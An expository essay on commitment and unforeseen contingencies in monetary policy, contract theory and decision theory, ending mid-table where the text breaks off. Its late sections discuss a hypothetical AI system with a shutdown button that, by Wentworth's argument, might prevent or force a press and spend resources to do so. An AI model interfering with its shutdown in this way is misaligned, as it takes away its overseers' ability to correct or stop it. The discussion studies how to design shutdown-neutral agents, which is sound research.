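In monetary policy the coverage of a rule follows from a calculation, so it does not depend on anybody's idea of friendship. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, use a standard model in which a central bank tries to keep both inflation and output steady. Let π_t be inflation in quarter t and x_t the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its potential. Let u_t be a shock that pushes up prices. The bank minimises the expected discounted sum

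E_0 Σ β^t (π_t² + λx_t²)

subject to, in every quarter,

π_t = βE_tπ_{t+1} + κx_t + u_t.

Here β is the discount factor, λ is the weight on output, κ is the effect of output on inflation, and E_t is what people expect in quarter t. Expected inflation is in the constraint because firms set today's prices partly by how they expect prices to change.

The bank's difficulty has a different source from the gym agent's, because the bank discounts exponentially and its objective never changes. Its promise to hold output down next quarter lowers expected inflation, and therefore inflation today. By next quarter, the bank has already had that benefit, and keeping the promise would only lower output.

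To find the best plan, attach a multiplier φ_t to each quarter's constraint and form

E_0 Σ β^t [½π_t² + ½λx_t² + φ_t(π_t − κx_t − βπ_{t+1} − u_t)].

The multiplier φ_t measures how much the bank would gain from a slight loosening of that quarter's constraint. Output x_t appears only in the terms for quarter t, so differentiating with respect to it gives λx_t = κφ_t. Inflation π_t appears in its own quarter's constraint and also in the previous quarter's, as the inflation that people were expecting. Differentiating with respect to it gives

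π_t + φ_t − φ_{t−1} = 0.

Replacing each φ by (λ/κ)x gives the committed rule:

π_t + (λ/κ)(x_t − x_{t−1}) = 0.

In the first quarter there is no earlier promise, so φ_{t−1} is zero and the x_{t−1} term is missing. A bank that cannot commit has to take expectations as given in every quarter. It minimises π_t² + λx_t² with E_tπ_{t+1} fixed, which gives

π_t + (λ/κ)x_t = 0.

The table shows how the two banks respond to a shock of size 1 that lasts one quarter, using Schaumburg and Tambalotti's parameter values (κ = 0.1, β = 0.99 and λ = 0.048).

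| Quarter | Inflation, no commitment | Output gap, no commitment | Inflation, committed | Output gap, committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | −1.72 | 0.64 | −1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.35 |

The committed bank spreads a milder recession over several quarters, and its total discounted loss is 0.64 instead of 0.83. By quarter 1 the shock is over and the bank could immediately return inflation and output to zero, so from then on it does worse by keeping its promise.

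### Shocks that nobody listed

The shock u_t does not appear in the committed rule because the bank chooses inflation and output but not the shock, so the term drops out in the differentiation. Giannoni and Woodford, in *Optimal Interest-Rate Rules*, derive rules with this property for a general class of linear models with a quadratic objective, and the rules remain optimal whatever statistical pattern the shocks follow. The rule therefore covers a price rise from a cause nobody had imagined, as long as the cause enters the inflation equation in the same place as u_t.

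The bank could instead have committed to setting x_t = 0.64x_{t−1} − 1.33u_t, which gives the same path as the original wording for one-quarter shocks. If the bank has only ever conceived of such shocks, it has no reason to prefer either wording. But a shock might arrive that fades by only 30 per cent each quarter. With the same parameter values and a public that understands both the shock and the policy, the results are as follows.

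| Policy | Output gap in the first quarter | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | −4.04 | 8.84 |
| Committed response written for one-quarter shocks | −1.33 | 7.24 |
| Committed relation between inflation and output | −2.39 | 3.99 |

Both banks that made commitments keep them exactly. The one that wrote down a response to the shock does little better than a bank with no commitment, because its figure of 1.33 was right only for shocks that last one quarter.

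With the better wording, the bank doesn't have to list possible shocks in advance, but it has more to do when one arrives. In the second part of their work, Giannoni and Woodford find that a rule that is optimal for every pattern of shocks is almost always implicit, meaning that the bank needs a model of the economy to work out which action satisfies it. In the example, the bank has to estimate how long the shock will last to arrive at −2.39.

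### Why the rule has to look back

A bank that makes a new plan treats last quarter's expectations as settled. It therefore sets φ_{t−1} to zero, as if last quarter's output gap had been zero, and the x_{t−1} term drops out. If the bank re-plans every quarter, the term stays out. Planning afresh in this way is the separability that resolute agents reject. Schaumburg and Tambalotti contrast it with planning from a "timeless perspective", under which a new central banker keeps the actual value of x_{t−1} and so continues the predecessor's plan.

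Giving the bank an objective does not solve the problem. Giannoni and Woodford use Lars Svensson's distinction between a general targeting rule, which gives the bank a loss function to minimise, and a specific targeting rule, which gives it a condition to satisfy. A bank that has only the loss function above, and minimises it afresh each quarter, can value every shock but behaves exactly like the bank without commitment. Evaluating outcomes from a fixed date would change nothing, because an exponential discounter's initial weights already agree with its later ones. An objective is enough for the gym agent because the benefit of exercising comes after the effort. By the time the bank has to keep its promise, it has already received the benefit, so it needs a rule, or a modified objective, that takes the past into account.

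Summing the committed rule over successive quarters turns it into a rule for the price level. It keeps the price level plus (λ/κ)x_t constant, so the bank eventually reverses any rise in prices. Giannoni's *Optimal Interest-Rate Rules in a Forward-Looking Model* compares rules that respond to the price level with the best of the more familiar Taylor rules, which set the interest rate by current inflation and output. The price-level rules yield higher welfare and are more robust to other patterns of shocks.

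The committed rule fails, however, when the surprise is a new constraint. The bank influences output through its interest rate, and the derivation assumes it can set that rate as low or high as it needs to. If spending collapses and the bank cannot set the negative rate it needs, output might fall to 3 per cent below potential for a quarter, whatever the bank has promised. Once the rate is free to move again, the rule requires the bank to compare current output with last quarter's, as if it had planned that shortfall. Under the same parameter values, the bank would bring output back only to 1.9 per cent below potential and let prices fall by 0.5 per cent. People who expected this would spend less, making the slump deeper from the start.

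Repeating the derivation with a floor on the interest rate reverses the instruction. The bank should promise output and inflation slightly above target for a while after the slump, because that promise encourages spending while the rate is stuck at the floor. The value of x_{t−1} is equally low in both cases, but in one the bank chose low output to hold down inflation, and in the other the floor caused it. A rule that depends only on that value will therefore give the wrong instruction in one of the two cases.

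### Commitments that may lapse

So far the committed bank has kept its plan forever. Schaumburg and Tambalotti mainly ask what happens if the plan might lapse. Each quarter, with fixed probability α, a new central banker takes over, ignores the predecessor's promises and commits to a new plan. A plan therefore lasts 1/α quarters on average, and the public knows α and takes it into account. The bank has full commitment when α = 0 and none when α = 1.

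The possibility of a lapse worsens outcomes before any lapse happens. If plans last two quarters on average, people only half believe the promise of continued restraint. After the one-quarter shock in the first table, inflation rises by 0.75 and output falls by 1.56, about midway between the figures for no commitment and full commitment. When a lapse happens, the new central banker benefits because output and inflation can return to zero immediately.

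Short commitments still achieve much of the gain from full commitment. The table shows how many quarters, on average, a plan must last to achieve at least a given share of that gain.

| Weight on output, λ | Half the gain | Three quarters | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 19 | 50 |

Schaumburg and Tambalotti favour a low weight on output, which they derive from household welfare in the model and describe as much lower than the weights usual in the literature. With that weight, a plan that lasts a year and a half on average achieves 78 per cent of the gain. If the bank cares equally about output and inflation, the same plan achieves less than half.

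They also suggest that a lapse could represent an extreme shock, after which the bank makes a new plan. If so, a commitment that covers ordinary events but lapses after rare surprises still has most of its value. This is encouraging for an agent that cannot foresee everything, but the result depends on the public knowing how often surprises come. People cannot work out the probability of an event that nobody has conceived of, although they may know roughly how often they have been surprised before.

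The result also depends on the kind of surprise. Schaumburg and Tambalotti assume that output is at its efficient level on average, so the bank has no standing reason to raise it. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues examine unanticipated permanent changes, such as a wider gap between what an hour of work produces and the least a worker would accept for doing it. If the bank cannot commit, inflation overshoots after such a change and then settles at a permanently higher level. They find that welfare is much lower than under inflation targeting, a simple rule that continues to apply after the change.

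### Commitments written in payoffs

A contract can sometimes cover a new case without describing it. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, show that if the parties can foresee the probabilities of their possible payoffs, being unable to describe the physical circumstances need not make them worse off. The contract uses numbers in place of actions that the parties cannot yet describe, and it specifies the payoffs they want in each case. Once the circumstances are known, one party states which actions are available and which number each corresponds to. The other party can challenge the statement, and penalties deter both from lying.

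Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a simpler example. A seller spends e₁ on research that determines the value v of a good to a buyer, and the buyer spends e₂ on an input that determines the seller's cost c. Neither of them can describe the good in advance, and no court can verify v or c. They agree that the buyer will later announce v, the seller will announce c, and the price will be v + c plus a constant k. If both tell the truth, the seller ends up with

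(v + c + k) − c − e₁ = v + k − e₁.

The seller therefore receives the full value of the research and spends the efficient amount on it. By the same reasoning, the buyer bears the full cost c and invests efficiently in reducing it.

The buyer would like to announce a low value so that he pays less. Suppose the good is worth 10 to him and he announces 6. The seller can challenge the announcement, in which case the buyer pays a fine and the seller offers him a choice between buying at 8 and not trading. Somebody who valued the good at 6 would not trade, so the buyer reveals that he lied if he accepts. If he had announced 10, the seller could not have made an offer that showed he was lying, and would have paid twice the fine for a failed challenge.

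The theorem assumes that both parties know the circumstances once they arise, that a court can verify which actions are feasible, and that the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate. It also assumes that the contract is welfare-neutral, meaning that it gives the parties the same payoffs in any two situations that differ only in ways that don't matter to them.

Maskin and Tirole give an example of why this last assumption matters. A worker produces a blue widget if he works and a red one if he shirks, and nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentioned colour could tie his pay to blue widgets, so he would not bear the risk that a widget turns out badly through no fault of his own. If nobody foresees the colours, his pay has to depend on quality, and he bears that risk. The central bank's x_{t−1} plays much the same role as the colour. Last quarter's output does not affect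 present or future payoffs in the model, so a commitment written only in terms of those payoffs would leave it out, even though the committed bank has to act on it.

The best-known objection is that the parties can renegotiate. The seller's penalty for a failed challenge must go to a third party, because otherwise the buyer would gain by making every challenge fail. But just before the seller pays, the two would rather split the money, and if the buyer expects a share, he again has a reason to make a justified challenge fail. Maskin attributes arguments of this kind to Ilya Segal and to Oliver Hart and John Moore, whose *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) answers Maskin and Tirole with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. Maskin replies by replacing the penalty with a bet between the two parties that each is equally likely to win. A large enough bet severely punishes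 a seller who dislikes risk, and on average it gives the buyer nothing.

An agent that commits itself alone has a different problem with truth-telling, because no counterparty can challenge it. If the gym agent's objective is to choose by its starting weights, it must accept the lessons if their benefit is worth more than 9. When the offer comes, it would rather refuse, and it can avoid accepting by persuading itself that the benefit is worth 8 when it is actually worth 14. A repaired agent has no such motive, since it gains nothing by its own weights from undervaluing the lessons.

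For truly unforeseen events, the most serious objection is to the assumption that the parties can forecast their payoffs. Dekel and colleagues think this assumption is inappropriate for such events, though they doubt that dropping it would change the results in interesting ways. Maskin accepts that such forecasting may be too much to expect of real people. The assumption is less demanding for the gym agent, which can wait until an offer arrives and value it then. But if the offer brings a kind of benefit that the agent has never had to compare with effort, the starting weights determine how much to discount the benefit but not what it is worth.

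## Agents with gaps in their preferences when new options appear

An agent that encounters an unfamiliar benefit may be unable to rank it against what it already has. It then has a preferential gap between the two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor regards them as exactly equal, so slightly improving one does not settle the choice. An agent with such gaps can lose out even if its preferences never change, unlike the gym agent, which lost out because its preferences shifted.

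Suppose a traveller cannot rank a week in the mountains (A) against a week by the sea (B). She prefers A+, the mountain week with $50 of spending money, to A, but she still cannot rank A+ against B. If A and B were exactly equal, she would prefer A+ to B, because anything better than A would also be better than B. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) show that it is one of three arguments of the same type, and derive the conditions of rationality under which such arguments reveal a gap in an agent's preferences.

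The traveller starts with A+. Somebody offers her B in exchange, and she may accept because she doesn't rank A+ above B. She may later accept an offer to swap B for A. If she makes both swaps, she is back in the mountains without the $50, although neither swap went against her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls cases like this "dynamic choice problems", where each choice seems reasonable on its own but the series serves the person badly.

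The traveller could have refused either swap, unlike the professor with circular preferences. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a post on LessWrong, distinguishes money pumps that an agent's preferences force on it from those that its preferences only permit. Petersen calls an agent "unexploitable" if it is immune to forced pumps, which is a weaker sense than usual, and "invulnerable" if it is immune to both kinds. The traveller is safe from forced pumps even if she never looks ahead, but to be safe from the other kind she needs a rule for choosing between options that her preferences don't rank.

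### A rule with a memory

The usual rule for agents with gaps, called maximality, permits an option if no other available option is better. From A+, A and B it permits A+ and B. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a stricter rule, strong maximality, which also removes any option exactly as good as one already removed. The two rules agree if preferences are transitive, because then any option better than A is also better than everything exactly as good as A. They can differ for agents that meet only a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which rules out cycles where each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Bradley shows that strong maximality always permits at least one option if and only if the agent meets this condition.

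Neither rule stops the drift if the traveller applies it to one swap at a time, because both permit A and B once A+ has gone. Petersen therefore applies strong maximality to whole plans and adds a memory. Under the resulting rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the traveller takes two steps whenever she has a choice:

1. She works out which of the plans still open to her are acceptable now, by strong maximality.
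2. She drops any of these plans that was unacceptable earlier, if another of them was acceptable then.

At the start, she can plan to keep A+, to swap once and keep B, or to swap twice and end with A. Ending with A is worse than keeping A+, so only A+ and B are acceptable. If she swaps once and holds B, step 1 lets her keep B or take A, because she cannot rank them. Step 2 then removes A because, of the two, only B was acceptable at the start, so she keeps B.

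Petersen describes the second step in the opening summary as dropping plans that another open plan "previously strictly dominated". Taken literally, that would not help the traveller, because only A+ was ever better than A, and she has given A+ up. The results depend on the version above, which compares whether each plan used to be acceptable.

Step 2 chooses only among plans that the agent finds acceptable now, so the rule never requires it to act against its present preferences. For the same reason, the rule would not help the gym agent. Once that agent has bought its membership, it prefers to go home, so step 1 leaves only that plan and step 2 changes nothing. The traveller's rule is still a commitment rather than a repair, but it should take less willpower than the gym agent's resolve, because she has no preference for A to resist.

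Petersen proves that an agent that knows which choices lie ahead and follows this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have reached. Plans that are acceptable at the start stay acceptable, and the agent never comes to accept a plan it would have rejected at the start, so it can replan at every step, as a naive agent does.

The result extends to trees with chance events if the agent values a plan by averaging over the ways chance might turn out, its preferences between plans stay the same over time, and the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The gym agent fails the second condition because its preferences change. The third would fail if, for example, a predictor put a prize in a transparent box only when it expected the agent to behave in a certain way on seeing the prize.

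A sophisticated agent doesn't need the assumption about probabilities. It works backwards from its last choices, and where several options are acceptable, it considers separately what would follow from each. With strong maximality alone, this method can still lead to an outcome worse than another available one, because it compares options only locally. Petersen proves that Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents this. For a resolute agent, the same result follows immediately, because its plan was acceptable at the start.

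The rule makes a present choice depend on an option that is no longer available. If the traveller planned afresh when she held B, she could take A. The rule therefore violates separability, which resolute agents also reject. Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness, which rules out preference gaps, and argues that being resolute is a problematic way to escape the pumps. Petersen's rule avoids one common complaint about resolute agents, that they act against their present preferences. But anyone who thinks forgone options are irrelevant will still ask why A+ should matter once the traveller has turned it down.

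### An exchange she had not thought of

Suppose now that the traveller at first sees only a choice between A+ and B, and believes her choice will be final. She takes B. The travel agency then tells her she can exchange the seaside week for a plain week in the mountains, a possibility that had never occurred to her.

If she had known that the agency might offer this exchange, she would have compared A+, B and A at the start, seen that A+ is better than A, and planned to refuse. Because she didn't know, she has faced two separate problems, A+ against B and then B against A. If she applies Dynamic Strong Maximality to the new problem alone, which includes no earlier choice, the rule permits A, so she can still lose the $50.

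Petersen's extended rule, Global Dynamic Strong Maximality, joins the new tree to the old one at the point where the agent stands. The agent then asks which of its present options would have been acceptable from the original starting point. The joined tree contains A+, B and A. From its start, B is acceptable and A is not, so the traveller must keep B even though she does not prefer it to A.

The global rule permits different choices depending on what she turned down earlier. The table shows what she may do when choosing between A and B.

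| Earlier choice | New problem taken alone | Global rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | A or B | A or B |
| Turned down A+ and took B | A or B | B |
| Turned down B with $50 and took A | A or B | A |

The traveller's preferences are the same in every row. Her commitment can apply to a case that nobody listed, but she needs a reliable record of what she has turned down. If she forgets that she turned down A+, she may take A. The committed central bank needed a similar memory of last quarter's output.

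To an observer, the traveller may seem to be honouring a sunk cost. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, uses incomplete preferences to help explain several habits that psychologists usually treat as anomalies, including the sunk cost effect and a tendency to stick with the status quo. The traveller's case gives one reason why such a habit might be sensible, since sticking with B protects her from ending up with something worse than the A+ she gave up.

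The global rule ignores what the agent learns about branches she did not take. Suppose she chose A over B when she thought both were final, and then discovered that she could have exchanged B for A+. She can no longer get A+. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake if it regarded A and B as equal, so the mistake comes from the agent's limited knowledge rather than from gaps in its preferences.

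The rule applies in the same way whether the traveller had dismissed the exchange as impossible or had never conceived of it, since it was missing from her decision tree in both cases. She still has to compare the new outcome with the ones she knew before. If the agency offered something so unfamiliar that she could not rank it against anything, this would count as another gap in her preferences, and the rule would allow her to take it. That would not expose her to a sure loss, but the rule would not help her decide.

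### How far the choice can narrow

Petersen calls this narrowing trammelling. The worry is that enough surprises will take away the freedom an agent's gaps gave it, until it behaves like an agent with complete preferences. Propositions 7 to 9 in the post limit how far this can go, assuming that the trees contain no chance events.

Proposition 7 covers surprises that add new routes to outcomes the agent already had in view, but no new outcomes. If two outcomes were both acceptable at first and both are still available, the agent remains free to take either. The proposition does not guarantee this freedom if either outcome was unacceptable at first. If the traveller had known about A from the beginning, for example, she would have rejected it then, so she might not be free to choose between A and B later.

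Proposition 8 allows new outcomes but assumes that preferences are transitive. No matter how the tree grows, the global rule lets the agent choose any available option if it cannot rank any of these options against another and does not prefer any outcome, available or not, to any of them. The traveller's choice between A and B does not meet this condition because she prefers A+ to A, even though she can no longer have A+.

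If an agent's preferences are not transitive, an unforeseen option can leave her with no acceptable choice. Suppose the traveller regarded A and B as exactly equal and preferred A+ to A, but could not rank A+ against B. She might give up A+ for B. If A then became available, strong maximality would rule out A because she prefers A+ to it, and then rule out B because she regards it as equal to A. With transitive preferences, she would have ranked A+ above B and kept A+.

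Proposition 9 also assumes that comparability is transitive: if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. Its outcomes then fall into classes, and it can compare two outcomes only if they belong to the same class. The traveller has one class containing A+ and A and another containing B. Petersen proves that the global rule always leaves the agent free to choose among the best outcomes of the different classes, so the agent has at least as many outcomes to choose from as there are classes. The traveller therefore remains free to choose between A+ and B, whatever surprises she meets.

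Suppose she can go to the mountains, the sea or a city, with $0, $50 or $100 to spend, and no amount of money makes her prefer one destination to another. She then cannot rank 27 pairs of holidays. The proposition guarantees her a free choice in only three of them, the pairs in which both holidays come with $100. She can lose her free choice in each of the other 24 after some history, but no single history removes it in all 24. Petersen's summary presents the result as an upper limit on narrowing, but the proof establishes a minimum amount of freedom that remains.

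That minimum also depends on each class having a best outcome. If more money always improves a holiday and there is no limit to the money, then for every holiday there is a better one, so the guarantee covers nothing.

The assumption about comparability is also a strong one for people. An extra $50 doesn't settle the choice between mountains and sea, but $5,000 probably would. The traveller can then compare the mountains plus $5,000 to both A and B, but she still cannot compare A to B. Her comparability is not transitive, so Proposition 9 does not apply to her, although Proposition 8 still does. Proposition 9 suits an agent whose gaps remain however much an option is sweetened. Petersen has such an agent in mind, an AI system of the kind Elliott Thornley proposed, which would have no preference between shutting down earlier and later.

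The post refers readers to a final version of the paper for the exact statements of the results on known and uncertain trees, but it includes the proofs of Propositions 7 to 9. Petersen lists a journal article, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, the article characterises the most permissive choice rule of a certain kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. Propositions 8 and 9 rest on the same assumption about preferences.

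Petersen did not have time to cover growing trees that contain chance events, and only suspects that the main conclusions would carry over to them. The omission matters because many surprises involve risk. For instance, the travel agency might offer an exchange for a week somewhere with unpredictable weather.

### Whether the gaps survive in behaviour

The post was partly a reply to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps has reason to get rid of them. They imagine sharing a pizza, with either of them able to veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth ranks anchovy last and Lorell ranks it first, so as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy correspond to A+, A and B.

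Wentworth vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that over 90 evenings they eat each topping 30 times. They could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto at random some of the time. If ten mushroom evenings become anchovy evenings and ten anchovy evenings become pepperoni evenings, they end up with 20 of mushroom, 30 of anchovy and 40 of pepperoni, and both are better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves until those preferences are complete. They present the argument as informal and acknowledge that, oddly, the pair looks ahead when signing the contract but not when trading.

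Petersen replies that the argument depends on which rule the pair uses. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality doesn't refuse every swap across a gap in its preferences. If it holds mushroom and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then swap anchovy for pepperoni, it rules out keeping mushroom and ends up with anchovy or pepperoni. A contract could not give it anything it prefers to either.

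In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that such an agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In his view, the narrowing still happens, but all at the first moment. He gave the example of an AI system with a shutdown button. If the system's initial plan is one in which nobody presses the button, it may prevent its operators from pressing it, and if the plan is one in which somebody does, it may make sure that happens. For safety, he cares about what the system does, not which other plans it would have found acceptable.

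Petersen answered that choosing an option is different from having to choose it. A mule that cannot rank hay against water may set off towards the hay, and an onlooker can then predict where it will end up, but the mule has not come to prefer hay. An agent that took B last time may take A+ when offered A+, A and B again. An observer also cannot treat the agent as merely indifferent between A+ and B, because an indifferent agent would always choose B with an extra $50 over A+, whereas an agent with a preference gap might still take A+.

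Petersen agreed that his rule is not enough to make a system safe to shut down. In Thornley's proposal, the gaps are meant to make the system neutral about shifting probability between earlier and later shutdown, and further requirements are meant to keep it from interfering with the button. Wentworth then asked more precisely whether a capable agent that follows the rule would still show its gaps in its behaviour. An agent that did would not spend resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but would still spend them on improvements that do not affect the button.

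The traveller's case suggests that an agent following only the global rule would sometimes pay. Suppose she has turned down A+ for B, the seaside week, and then learns that the agency will move her to A unless she pays $10. She cannot rank A against B less $10. In the joined tree, A+ beats A, but nothing beats B less $10, because B at no extra charge is no longer on offer. The rule therefore requires her to pay. An AI system in the same position would spend resources to stay on one side of a gap, as Wentworth feared.

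However, if she had turned down B with $50 in favour of A, and the agency then threatened to move her to B, the rule would require her to pay to stay in the mountains. No complete ranking fits both choices, because it would have to put B less $10 above A and A less $10 above B, which is impossible if she would always rather keep the $10. So Wentworth is right that, after one particular choice, she can behave as if she had settled which week she prefers, but Petersen is right that her behaviour across different histories does not come from complete preferences.

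Another commenter raised a related problem that arises even without surprises. If an agent holds A and can reach A+ only through B, the rule requires it to give up A for B at the first step. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either A+ or B, so neither has become mandatory. But the commenter was worried about the first step itself. If moving from A to B changes whether somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent's freedom to choose between the final outcomes does little to address that worry.

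Petersen said that he could not give a definite answer because he had not yet formally described an agent that follows both his rule and Thornley's other requirements, but he regarded his results as grounds for optimism. The order of the two steps gives some support to his optimism. The agent uses its memory only to choose among plans it finds acceptable now, so if it strictly preferred leaving the button alone to paying to influence the button, step 1 would rule out paying before the agent used its memory. The traveller had no such preference, and this argument does not show whether training could reliably produce one in an AI system.

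## Keeping or revising a commitment after learning what it left out

A commitment can settle a choice clearly and still be a mistake, because the agent made it without knowing something relevant. Suppose the gym agent has bought its membership and is about to exercise as planned when it discovers that exercise will strain its back, a possibility it had never conceived of. The injury comes one step after the exercise, at the same time as the benefit.

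| Cost of the injury | Buy, then exercise (starting weights) | Buy, then go home (starting weights) | Exercise (today's weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.33 | −1 | −3 |
| 10 | −2.33 | −1 | −6 |

An agent that ignores what it has discovered will exercise in every row. An agent that makes a new plan using today's weights, which value going home at 0, goes home in every row, even the one where it has discovered nothing. A third agent asks what it would have planned at the start if it had known about the injury. It exercises when the harm from the injury is 4 and goes home when the harm is 10. When the harm is 4, it would rather not have bought the membership, but it can't undo the purchase, and exercising is the better of its two remaining plans.

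In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) draw the same contrast for updateless agents, which follow the policy that looks best from an earlier standpoint even after they have learned more. A closed-minded agent ignores awareness growth and keeps its plan. An open-minded agent works out what probabilities it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best by those probabilities. It considers only policies that match what it has already done, just as the gym agent had to take its purchase as given.

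The closed-minded policy is not always well defined. For example, a board game player might discover a rule that forbids the move she had committed to. Macé and colleagues suggest that she could then be open-minded in that case, or make the permitted move closest to the one she planned.

An agent could avoid the problem by thinking longer before it commits, but it may not have time. In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive towards each other, and the first to throw out her steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. Macé and colleagues worry that early artificial general intelligences will face the same pressure to commit before their rivals do, and so before they have thought of much that matters.

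### An opponent who never swerves

Their main example is a version of Chicken in which the opponent moves first but perfectly predicts how Alice will respond. Alice loses 10 if both dare and crash, 1 if she swerves while he dares, and nothing if she dares while he swerves. At first she can conceive only of an ordinary opponent, who dares if he predicts that she would swerve and swerves if he predicts that she would dare. She therefore commits to daring whatever he does, expecting him to swerve and cause her no loss.

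Then she sees him dare, which should have been impossible. This makes her think of an opponent who dares no matter what she does. Macé and colleagues call such an opponent "crazy", but the label also covers one who has mispredicted her. In more realistic bargaining, he might have committed to a principle of fairness she had never thought of. Let p be the probability Alice now thinks she should have given to such an opponent at the start.

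| Alice's response to a dare | Against an ordinary opponent | Against a crazy one | Expected value | At p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice gets 1 less from swerving than from daring against an ordinary opponent and 9 more against a crazy one, so swerving is the better policy if the probability p of a crazy opponent is above 1/10. At p = 1/2, Alice swerves if she is open-minded but still dares if she is closed-minded.

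Open-minded Alice sometimes keeps her commitment even when doing so hurts her. Suppose p is 1/20. The policy of daring is worth −0.5, which is better than the −1 from swerving, so she dares. But an ordinary opponent would have predicted this and swerved, so an opponent who dares must be crazy, and she crashes. An agent that planned afresh after seeing the opponent dare would compare −10 for crashing with −1 for swerving, and would swerve whatever the value of p. Alice dares because she adds the possibility of a crazy opponent to her original beliefs but doesn't update them on what her opponent did.

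An ordinary opponent can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. He predicts her whole policy, including what she would do after conceiving of a crazy opponent. If p is above 1/10, he knows that daring will make her consider that possibility and that she will then swerve. So he dares, and she loses 1. He would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice, and she would have lost nothing and never thought of crazy opponents.

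### Two aims that conflict

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if, for some adversary and some set of probabilities, the adversary does best by making the agent aware of something and the agent's best policies afterwards are worth less against that adversary than its earlier ones were. This differs from a money pump because nobody trades with Alice and her new policy does better than the old one across all the opponents she might meet. She is worse off only when her opponent turns out to be ordinary.

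Ex-ante optimality requires an agent to follow the policy that was best at the start, judged by the probabilities it now accepts. If p is above 1/10, this requires Alice to swerve after a dare, but being unexploitable requires her to dare. She can't meet both requirements because she can't tell the two kinds of opponent apart when she has to respond.

Macé and colleagues therefore define two kinds of open-minded agent. An ex-ante optimal agent always revises its policy in the way described above. An unexploitable agent does the same unless revising would make it exploitable, in which case it accepts only policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

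In Chicken, the unexploitable agent behaves like the closed-minded one, but in other cases it may not. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that might eat an invasive cactus. She hasn't considered that the moth might become a pest and eat native plants. Suppose she commits to releasing the moth and then thinks of this risk. If she is closed-minded, she releases it anyway. Both kinds of open-minded agent would reconsider, since no adversary would gain from having made her think of the risk.

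Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version and think the other version gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. If Alice accepts p = 1/2, she has to value the unexploitable policy at −5, when she could have had −1. The loss is real, because any crazy opponent she meets will make her aware that such opponents exist and then crash into her. Their case is stronger because Alice would also have planned to swerve if she had been fully aware from the beginning, and ordinary opponents would have exploited that too, so learning late leaves her no more exposed to them.

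This defence depends on Alice having the right p. If she overestimates it, she yields to ordinary opponents for nothing.

### Where the new probability comes from

Alice had no value for p before she conceived of a crazy opponent, and ordinary Bayesian updating can't give her one, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities she had already considered. The open-minded policy needs a separate method for setting probabilities, and Macé and colleagues leave that choice open. The value 1/2 comes from the principle of indifference, which gives each kind of opponent the same probability. They call this example unrealistic. Alice might do better to consider how evolution or a similar process shapes how opponents reason, and how often it would produce an opponent who dares regardless.

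Reverse Bayesianism, a rule associated with the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, applies to the possibilities that the agent already knew. If two of these possibilities, A and B, cannot both be true, awareness growth should leave the ratio P(A)/P(B) unchanged. The rule does not directly fix the probability of the new possibility.

Suppose Alice originally gave ordinary opponents a probability of 75 per cent and timid ones, who always swerve, 25 per cent. She then conceives of crazy opponents and gives them 9 per cent. Under reverse Bayesianism, she divides the other 91 per cent between ordinary and timid opponents in the old ratio of three to one.

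| How she divides the other 91 per cent | Value of daring | Value of swerving after a dare |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 ordinary, 1/4 timid | −0.90 | −0.77 |
| 19/20 ordinary, 1/20 timid | −0.90 | −0.95 |

If she keeps the old ratio, she should swerve. But once she thinks of people who dare regardless, she might also suspect that timid people are rarer than she had assumed. If she cuts their share of the remainder to 1/20, she should dare. Macé and colleagues report an objection of this kind from Anna Mahtani and from Steele and Stefánsson. Awareness growth can be evidence about the relative probabilities of the old possibilities, so the ratio between them should not always stay fixed.

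In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) offers a rule that allows some ratios to change. Suppose a patient thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4, and C with probability 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient had no probability for C2, so he cannot update directly on this news. Under Piermont's rule, the patient first divides the 1/4 he gave to C between the variants, for example equally, and then removes C2 and scales up the remaining probabilities.

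| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
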